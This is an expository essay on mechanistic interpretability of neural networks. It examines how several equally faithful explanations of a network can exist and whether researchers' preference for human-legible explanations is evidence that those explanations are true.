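# Human legibility as a hidden preference in choosing explanations of neural networks

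## What is a mechanistic explanation, and where can human preference enter?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers don't write that computation themselves. They choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good. Anyone with access to the network can then inspect every multiplication in it and still have little idea why it gave a particular answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers in a sense already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but that knowing these facts is not enough to understand it. The field looks for a shorter description, in the form of an algorithm that a person can follow and that faithfully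 simplifies the arithmetic.

An explanation can meet one of those demands without meeting the other. Several different algorithms may pass the same tests of faithfulness, and researchers then tend to keep the one with familiar parts, such as named variables or a textbook procedure. Such an explanation is legible, meaning that a person can follow it easily because its parts match concepts the person already has. Legibility may or may not be evidence that the explanation describes the computation the network really performs, and researchers seldom state how much weight they give to legibility.

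### Activations, features and circuits

When a network processes an input, each of its units produces a number called an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a chatbot's activations as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. The activations of one layer form a vector. A layer with two units turns each input into a point on a plane, such as (3, 4), and a layer with thousands of units turns it into a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

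A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example, taken from earlier work on vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction carried gender and another royalty. If several features are present at once, they are represented by the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ and so on, where each W is a feature's direction and each x is how strongly that feature is present.

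A neural network layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature occurred. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When the features were absent from 90% of inputs, it kept all five and spread their directions like the corners of a pentagon. Because these directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together and the network can filter out some of the noise.

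Superposition would explain why single units are often poor objects of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a small language model in which one unit was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers would prefer monosemantic units, which are active for only one describable thing. To get them, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. In the run they studied most closely, the layer had 512 units and the dictionary had 4,096 latents.

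Suppose an autoencoder has a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly from three parts of (1, 0) plus four parts of (0, 1), or from five parts of (0.6, 0.8) alone. Training penalises the total strength of the latents used, which is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so it favours the single latent. The penalty doesn't depend on whether people can understand the latents. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that unreadable directions would satisfy the training objective just as well. After training, a person or a language model names a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Automated interpretability scores measure how well such a description predicts the latent's activity. Bricken and colleagues take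 no position on whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

Natural language autoencoders, a newer tool, do not use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one network turns an activation into a few fragments of English, and a second rebuilds the activation from them. Here too, the rebuilding does not require readable text. According to Šekrst and Geld, the developers keep the English readable by starting training with written summaries and then penalising the first network for drifting from that style.

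Elhage and colleagues considered reserving the word "feature" for properties that people understand. They hesitated because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet recognised. Instead, they provisionally define a feature as any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit. This definition allows for what could be called an alien decomposition, a way of dividing the computation into parts that is as faithful as a legible one but matches no human concepts.

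Features combine into circuits, the parts of a network that researchers credit with a given behaviour. The research programme goes back to *Zoom In* by Olah and colleagues (2020), who proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits recur across networks. In an image classifier, they traced a dog-head detector to detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector to detectors for wheels and windows. In language models, features can represent intermediate facts. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in which the model Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the experimenters replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

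### An algorithm and a place for it

Replacing "Texas" with "California" tests both whether the network uses the state as an intermediate step and whether these particular activations hold it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanistic explanation in two matching parts: a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the correspondence between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. For a network that recognises rectangles, the "what" might be to detect edges, detect right angles, and confirm that there are four right angles. The "where" would be the units that hold the answer to each step. Two explanations with the same algorithm but different units are different explanations, and they are incompatible if both are meant to describe how the network produces the same behaviour.

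The algorithm with its named variables is the high-level model. The correspondence is the alignment map, which could be as simple as the rule "the variable is true whenever this unit exceeds 0.5". But variables often spread over many units, so researchers commonly let the map first transform a whole layer into new coordinates, then assign groups of coordinates to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies allow only linear transformations, such as rotations, because they assume that networks store information linearly. The underlying theory requires only that the transformation be reversible.

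Some researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, while others write down an algorithm and then look for it in the network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction between reverse engineering, where researchers look for the role of a given component, and concept-based work, where they look for the component that fills a given role. In their account, researchers doing reverse engineering decompose the network, describe the parts and then check the descriptions, returning to one of the first two steps if a check fails.

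*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the approach that begins with the algorithm. The researcher proposes a high-level model, searches for an alignment between it and the network (later work automates this step with distributed alignment search), and tests the result with interchange interventions. The paper illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network first adds the first two numbers and stores their sum. If an experimenter runs it on 1, 2 and 3 but replaces the stored sum with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3, or 12.

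### An interchange intervention by hand

The logical function XOR ("one or the other, but not both") is small enough to check completely. One algorithm for it is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), which has two intermediate variables.

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the base input is (0, 0) and the source input is (1, 1). When the algorithm runs on the source, its OR variable is 1. We then run it on the base with the OR variable set to 1 and everything else left alone. The AND variable keeps its base value of 0, so the output is 1 AND NOT 0, which is 1. This prediction is sharp because both inputs give 0 without the intervention.

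We can perform the same operation on a network. Suppose it has two hidden units (units between input and output), one active if at least one input is 1 and the other only if both inputs are 1. The alignment map pairs the OR variable with the first unit. We record that unit's activation on (1, 1), paste it into the run on (0, 0), and let the rest of the network finish. The network outputs 1, which matches the algorithm's output under the same intervention.

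A different network could have hidden units that detect "a without b" and "b without a", and output 1 if either is active. It also computes XOR perfectly. But both hidden units are inactive on (0, 0) and on (1, 1), so pasting an activation from one of these runs into the other leaves the output at 0, whereas the algorithm predicts 1. No alignment map on this layer could fix the mismatch, because the layer's activations are the same for both inputs. In the terms of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), the algorithm is behaviourally faithful to this network, because their outputs match, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness, because their intermediate steps do not.

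Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) turns the procedure into a score:

IIA = (interventions on which network and high-level model give the same output) ÷ (all interventions tried)

XOR has four inputs, so there are sixteen pairs of base and source. For the OR variable, the network with the "at least one" unit agrees on all sixteen, an IIA of 100%. Aligning the OR variable with the "a without b" unit of the other network gives agreement on ten of the sixteen, or 62.5%. Four of those ten pairs use the same input as base and source, so they only test whether the network computes XOR. An algorithm can therefore get a middling IIA even if the network does not run it. Researchers cannot try every pair in large networks, so they estimate the score from a sample. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) uses the same proportion to measure how faithfully an algorithm describes a language model.

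An IIA score evaluates one algorithm paired with one alignment map, so even a perfect score does not rule out that another pair would score equally well. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests. Méloux and colleagues counted how often this holds for small networks.

### Faithful and plausible

IIA doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. Much of the earlier work on explaining machine learning did use people's opinions, gathered in studies where users rated explanations or worked with them. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) warns of a danger in this. Herman calls an explanation strategy descriptive if it matches the underlying model as closely as its format permits, and persuasive if it sacrifices some of that accuracy to suit the user. Even ordinary simplification is persuasive in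 this sense. A decision tree, a branching series of questions, might need forty levels to describe a model, and a researcher might cut it to ten because nobody could follow forty.

People tend to understand and trust explanations that fit what they already expect. Where their expectations are wrong, explanations will, past some point, score higher in a user study because they resemble the error. Researchers then publish and copy the methods with the best scores, which compounds the bias, and they may never discover why those methods scored well. Herman reports no experiment on this, so the paper establishes the risk but not its size.

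Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, cite Herman for the distinction and state it in the terms used here. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. They show how much the two can differ with an invented system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's decision. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because silly-looking highlights warn them off bad answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. The danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation is clearest in court, where a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with such an explanation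 than with none.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in testing faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. Interchange interventions keep this judgement out of the test itself, but not out of the earlier choice of which explanation to test. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any simplification loses information and must go wrong on some inputs. Human preference can therefore affect the choice between explanations with nearly equal scores, since a researcher may accept a slightly lower score for a much clearer explanation.

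An explanation's legibility is distinct from its faithfulness and from how convincing it is. Nobody can follow a complete list of a network's weights, although the list is perfectly faithful. The claim that a chess program always moves its leftmost piece is easy to follow but convinces no one. When explanations pass the same faithfulness tests, legibility can break the tie, and it can do so at four points in the work.

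1. In choosing candidate algorithms, researchers can test only what occurs to them, which is likely to be a textbook method or the way they would do the task themselves.
2. In restricting the alignment map, they decide which ways of reading a variable off the activations will count, and so which variables they are able to find.
3. In labelling the parts, they look for short descriptions in existing words, and a part that has none may end up as noise or drop out of the account.
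4. In deciding when to stop looking, they may take the moment when an explanation makes sense as the end of the search, before anyone has tried to find a rival.

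## How many equally faithful explanations can one network have?

Networks small enough to check exhaustively usually have a great many equally faithful explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logic tasks and counted every explanation that passed the field's tests. They counted separately for the two usual approaches, starting with the circuit and starting with the algorithm.

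### Every explanation of a small XOR network

In the main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each computes XOR. An exhaustive search found 85 circuits that still computed XOR without error when the rest of the network was deleted. A second search went through each of these circuits layer by layer, looking for logic gates that fitted the activations. A unit could count as an AND gate, for example, if some threshold on its activation separated the cases where both of its inputs were true from all the others. The average circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543. The true number is higher, because the search left out gates spread over several units.

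A search that started with algorithms tested only two ways of computing XOR and found 159 alignment maps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), not counting maps already covered by a more complete one. Both algorithms had perfect maps, so neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

Two formulas for XOR can have quite different inner variables:

- Formula 1: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
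- Formula 2: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the input (1, 1), both inner variables of Formula 1 are true and both inner variables of Formula 2 are false. A network that runs Formula 1 detects that both inputs are present and cancels the output it would otherwise give, a step that Formula 2 doesn't need.

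A single unit can also have two valid interpretations. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 valid interpretations of one circuit. Two of its units have activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0) that lie between those for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a threshold fits in either gap. Each unit computes "not both" if the threshold separates (1, 1) from the other inputs, and "neither" if it separates (0, 0) from them. In half of the interpretations, the first unit computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", and in the other half the roles are reversed.

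### From toy networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid alignment map, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

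Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of rival explanations, presumably because the tasks competed for the same units. The decline was significant up to four tasks and then levelled off. Large models learn an enormous number of tasks, so there is some reason to hope that they have less room for rival explanations, but they also have far more units, which could leave more room.

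An exhaustive search is impossible in a network of realistic size. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few small layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can extend it into a circuit for the whole network. They counted circuits but not the possible interpretations of each, and the task is still very easy.

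Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) later looked for rival circuits in a language model, GPT-2, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used a standard test called indirect object identification, in which the model reads a sentence where John and Mary go shopping and John hands over a drink, and has to name the recipient, Mary. The researchers trained a filter that keeps or cuts each connection in the model, then trained another with a penalty for reusing connections the first had kept. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each solved the task perfectly with the rest of the model switched off. Removing either one reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance. After twenty such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues still regard these circuits as causally relevant, but think none of them should be called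 *the* mechanism.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran a smaller test on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answer "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz selected twelve units and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was asked who the main character is, which changed the answer to "Simba". He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. Of 28 questions on which the full group changed the answer, 17 had two non-overlapping subsets that could each change it alone. This happened mostly when the model was unsure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the data.

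These experiments show that non-uniqueness also occurs outside toy networks, but they mostly concern where in the network a computation happens. Two circuits with few connections in common might still run the same algorithm.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The evidence on rival algorithms in language models comes from Sutter and colleagues, who asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

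1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs produce identical activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The XOR network that detects "a without b" and "b without a" shows how this works. It runs Formula 2, and it resisted Formula 1 earlier only because it violates the second assumption: the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) look the same in its hidden layer. Now suppose that the input (1, 1) leaves a tiny trace in the layer, (0.01, 0.01), and that the network outputs 1 whenever the two activations add up to more than 0.5. The trace makes no difference to the output, but an alignment map can use it:

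| Activations | When they occur | Coordinate for "a OR b" | Coordinate for "a AND b" | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | input (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | input (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | input (0, 1) | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | input (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.02, 0.02) | never | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.03, 0.03) | never | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |

Here 1 and 1.1 both count as true. If the base input is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the base's "a OR b" coordinate with the source's changes the coordinates to (1, 0). The map translates these back into the activations (1, 0), and the network outputs 1, as Formula 1 predicts. Every other swap works too, so Formula 1 gets an IIA of 100% on a network built to run Formula 2. This score comes from the map rather than from the network's own computation. The map contains a lookup table that sends each combination of Formula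 1's variables to activations that produce the right output, and the last two rows use activations that no input produces.

Sutter and colleagues then trained alignment maps on real networks. For indirect object identification, they used Pythia models, a family of public language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one inner variable records the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA reached 100% even on randomly initialised models, which have had no training and cannot do the task. Such models violate the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also arises in cases the theorem doesn't cover. With a linear map, IIA in the 410-million-parameter model instead followed the model's own progress, and came close to 100% only once training was complete.

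The maps had limits. In a task about whether two pairs of objects match, IIA stayed near 50% for one of the three algorithms even with a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small. IIA was also low on indirect object identification when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Experimenters can detect a map that has memorised names by holding some names out of training.

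Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but a perfect score is uninformative if they allow every map. Nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to accept in exchange for a better score. Linear maps can also mislead. In one experiment in *Parasite Features* (2026), a linear map more flexible than a rotation made it look as though the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

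### An alien decomposition by rotation

Rotations are among the most cautious maps in use, and even they allow rival decompositions. Suppose that a layer has two features, how French a text is (x) and how legal it is (y), and that a French text with some legal vocabulary has the activation (3, 1). Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

u = (x + y) ÷ √2

v = (y − x) ÷ √2

The activation is now (2.83, −1.41). No information is lost, because x = (u − v) ÷ √2 and y = (u + v) ÷ √2 recover exactly 3 and 1. If the next layer computes 2x + y, which is 7 here, we can equally describe it as computing 2.12u − 0.71v, which is also 7.

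Interventions don't distinguish the two descriptions either. A source text with the activation (1, 5) has a u of 4.24. If we paste that value into the first text, the rotated description predicts an output of 2.12 × 4.24 − 0.71 × (−1.41), or 10. In the original coordinates, the altered activation is (4, 2), which gives an output of 2 × 4 + 2, also 10. Each description gets a perfect IIA when its own variables are swapped. In two dimensions, a person could still call u "French or legal" and v "more legal than French". In a layer with thousands of dimensions, each rotated coordinate can blend thousands of features, and no short description would fit.

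*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains that the same holds for any reversible change of variables. The new variables give a causally equivalent model, although changing one of them may require a complicated operation on the old model. However, researchers cannot simply ban rotations. In a network trained on a pair-matching task, no groups of individual units corresponded to the steps "are the first two the same?" and "are the last two the same?", but rotating the layer revealed both.

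Other facts about the network can favour one set of axes. Many networks apply a non-linear step to each unit separately, such as setting negative activations to zero. If x and y are single units, this step turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). In the rotated coordinates it turns (1.41, −2.83) into (2.12, −2.12), and no rule that treats u and v separately would do that. How often the features occur also matters. If few texts are both French and legal, most activations look like (3, 0) or (0, 2), with only one non-zero coordinate, whereas the rotated coordinates need two non-zero numbers for each. Neither fact depends on whether anyone has a word for x or y, so both could also favour axes that nobody can name. Researchers have also compared original and rotated axes in real vision networks.

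### Are the rivals really different?

Some of the competing explanations in these counts differ only in wording. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found perfect alignments for four. Two of the four use the same units and differ only in whether they label a unit "a AND b" or "NOT (a AND b)", so a fair count would merge them. Explanations that place a unit's threshold differently would still count separately, because they disagree about which inputs make a variable true.

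Explanations can also differ in their level of detail without conflicting. Méloux and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing only explanations of the same behaviour that simplify the network in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a more general criterion, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They tested an approximation of it on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting networks and duplicate-finding ones. So it may be possible to measure how serious a disagreement between two explanations is.

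The evidence from circuits in language models is mixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of words, some with common words and others with rare ones. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with rare words also worked on common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search method draws from a pool of interchangeable circuits.

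Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much deeper disagreement in GPT-2. He varied seven choices an analyst must make, such as how to disable a connection and how to measure the damage, using only settings from published code. He then turned each resulting circuit into a standard statement of the kind EU law requires in documentation for high-risk AI systems. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of analyses. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common mainly to late layers. The circuits were also functionally uncorrelated, so they were not one mechanism described in several ways. Part of the disagreement was only about circuit size, but 27% of pairs still disagreed when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only which layers dominated.

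The two results are compatible, since Makou and colleagues kept one search method and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. Repeating a procedure seems to produce mostly variants of one explanation, and switching to another reasonable procedure seems able to produce a competing one. However, Mahale studied one model on one task, and a third of his circuits had only ten connections.

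### Does uniqueness matter?

One can accept that a network has several equally faithful explanations and not see this as a problem. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the network, even if another would do as well. Their example is a dispute over distributed alignment search. Makelov and colleagues objected that its interventions can work through dormant pathways, which the network doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that the resulting explanations still allow prediction and manipulation.

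The pragmatic view is more demanding than it sounds. The memorising maps of Sutter and colleagues predicted the effects of interventions perfectly until the names changed, so they fail as tools for prediction as well as descriptions of the mechanism. An intervention can also change a model's behaviour reliably while suggesting a false explanation of it. In a separate experiment, Yavuz found twelve units that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The units carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and apparently no information about any particular city.

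Rival explanations that survive tests on new inputs are harder to dismiss or to choose between. Someone who only wants to steer the model on inputs like those already tested can use any of them. An auditor usually wants to know what the model will do in untested situations, where explanations that have agreed so far may lead to different predictions. Mahale adds that an audit is worth commissioning only if a second auditor would reach the same conclusion.

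Those who do want a single explanation need another criterion, and simplicity is the obvious candidate. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the options to one explanation, and they ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation of a network because it involves one more unit.

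## Is an explanation's ease of understanding evidence that it is true?

When simplicity doesn't decide between several faithful explanations, a researcher may still prefer the one that gives the most insight. Philosophers of science disagree about whether the insight an explanation gives is a reason to believe it. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) distinguishes the likeliest explanation, which is the most probable, from the loveliest, which would provide the most understanding if it were correct. For example, the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly true but explains hardly anything.

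According to Lipton, scientists judge the loveliest hypothesis, the one that would best explain the evidence, to be the most probable. He thinks the qualities that make an explanation lovely include scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity, but he does not list familiarity. A legible explanation often seems lovely because the reader already knows its parts, but one in unfamiliar terms might give more understanding once people learned them.

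Lipton is more confident that scientists reason this way than that they are right to do so. He asks why we should suppose that ours is "the loveliest of all possible worlds", but adds that the success of any other inductive method would be just as mysterious. Woodward (2024) goes further in *Inference to the Only Explanation*, denying that how well a hypothesis would explain things is a guide to its truth, with one exception. Lipton also notes that scientists can only choose the best explanation they have thought of, and should accept it only if it is good enough. For example, a researcher who compares three textbook algorithms as explanations of a network may choose the best of them even though all three are wrong.

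### How strong is the preference?

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) measured how much people favour explanations with fewer causes. She asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. When the students were not told how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

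In a second experiment, 144 students learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, and the other two diseases affected 250 and 220. If those two occur independently, about 73 aliens have both (250 × 220 ÷ 750), so the two-disease explanation is about one and a half times as likely as the single-disease one. Even so, 61% of the students chose the single disease. When the two-disease explanation was ten times as likely, over a third chose the single disease.

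Lombrozo's statistical analysis suggested that these students started with a bias toward the simple explanation and then weighed the numbers properly, rather than giving the numbers too little weight. As a group, they behaved as if they had believed, before seeing any numbers, that the simple explanation was about four times as likely as the complex one.

The choice also seemed to distort what people remembered. In a third experiment, 108 students watched aliens on a screen instead of reading totals. In the version where two diseases were twice as likely as one, students who chose the single disease later estimated that 19% of the population had it, while those who chose two diseases estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%.

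When Lombrozo told students in the last experiment that about 73 aliens had both diseases, the share choosing the single disease fell to 17%. Asking other students for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without giving them that number, made no significant difference. So people seem to rely on simplicity when the probabilities are hard to work out, and most stop when they are told the answer. But when a researcher's rival explanations have passed the same tests, nobody can tell the researcher which is more probable.

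*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults in which the preference was strongest for cases like Treda's and reversed under one of the other causal structures. Both studies varied the number of causes, not their familiarity. They show how a preference can act as a hidden prior probability, but they don't measure how strongly interpretability researchers favour familiar algorithms.

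### The feeling of understanding and the skill

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the feeling of understanding something is a kind of confidence, which is a poor sign of truth. He cites a study in which people answered questions about common causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, and when they gave odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. Physicists show the same overconfidence in their own field.

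Hindsight adds to the problem. After three to six months, 84% of people who had forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been. Anyone who explains a network's behaviour already knows what the behaviour is, so the explanation may seem more inevitable than it was.

Trout suggests that people look for an explanation until one feels right and then stop considering alternatives. Ptolemy, for example, was so sure that the earth was at the centre of the universe that he called it idle to look for further causes of heavy things falling towards it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) cites experiments by Frank Keil and colleagues in which ordinary people routinely overestimated how deeply they understood things, and argues that scientists may do so too.

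The feeling of understanding can also accompany a correct theory, as it did when Darwin found natural selection satisfying. But Trout holds that the feeling is a valid cue only if the explanation is accurate, which doesn't help someone who is trying to find out whether the explanation is accurate.

Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, replied to Trout that understanding matters to knowledge and is more than a feeling. *Discussion note* (de Regt, 2004) defends a pragmatic conception of understanding, and he later tied understanding to skill. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. We can test for this kind of understanding by asking someone to predict roughly what will happen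 if an experimenter disables part of a circuit. Someone who understands the circuit in de Regt's sense should be able to do this, while someone who only feels they understand it will often get it wrong.

Whether a theory meets the criterion depends on the scientists' skills and background, and de Regt and Dieks stress that this can change over time. An explanation that nobody can use today may become intelligible with practice. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt argues that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility, not truth, so even fictional models can provide understanding. He does not treat intelligibility as a sign of truth. His argument is a good reason to want legible explanations of networks, but not a reason to think that the networks compute what the explanations describe.

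Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call a quality an explanatory virtue if it reliably indicates truth, and an explanatory value if scientists prize it. Researchers clearly value legibility, but whether it is also a virtue depends on what neural networks are like.

### Reasons to expect legible networks

Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, and doing this well requires keeping track of many distinctions that people draw. Other networks learn tasks, such as arithmetic, whose structure people have already worked out. In both cases, human concepts would be useful to the network, so we should expect to find some of them inside it.

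Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a more general argument, based on the "no miracles" argument for believing scientific theories. Networks make accurate predictions about new data, which would be a miracle if their internal structure did not correspond, at least roughly, to structure in the world. Similarly, if an explanation of a network successfully predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of interventions, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation did not approximate the network's own computation.

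Lipton raises an objection to the original no-miracles argument that also applies here. For any set of successful predictions, many incompatible theories make the same predictions, and the truth of any of them would explain the success equally well. Méloux and colleagues' small XOR network is an example. The no-miracles argument therefore supports the belief that a network has learned some real structure, but it helps little in choosing between descriptions that all predict well.

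John Wentworth's 2021 natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to favour human concepts in particular. It has three parts. First, most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away, so a short summary contains nearly everything that matters at a distance. For instance, the temperature of a gas affects things across the room, but the exact positions of its molecules hardly matter there. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use. Third, a wide range of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same summaries. If Wentworth is right, a network that learns about the same world as people should also find concepts such as "temperature" or "tree".

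The hypothesis is more plausible for what a network represents than for how it calculates. A network may well represent trees, but the intermediate steps it uses to recognise a tree or add two numbers need not summarise anything in the world. Even if networks become more alike as they improve, as some researchers believe, they could converge on concepts that people lack.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the underlying hope as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is that humans can understand all (in the strong form) or most (in the weak form) of what is important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. They define alien concepts as ones that matter to a machine's computation but that people could not grasp even with effort and good translation. If machines rely heavily on such concepts, they write, interpretability may be fundamentally flawed, and researchers who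 pursue it for safety should consider doing something else. They do not argue that the principle is true, but invite others to formalise it and then prove or refute it.

The principle is also too weak to support a preference for legibility. It concerns what people could understand with unlimited time, memory aids and good explanations, and many of the concepts they learned this way would be new to them. Even if the strong form is true, the correct explanation of a network may be one that nobody finds legible yet.

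### Reasons to expect the opposite

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), point out that under a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that the trained network has millions of weights. They conclude that the learning procedure is much easier to understand than the trained network. In their view, a network does have a compact explanation, but it describes how the network came about and not the steps it takes.

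In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein compare learning in brains and artificial networks to evolution, which fits organisms to their environments without any understanding of the principles involved. With enough weights and enough varied examples, a network can fit the data directly and handle new cases by interpolating between those it was trained on, without needing to find a simple rule. If a rule describes the network's behaviour well, this may be because the examples followed the rule rather than because the network applies it.

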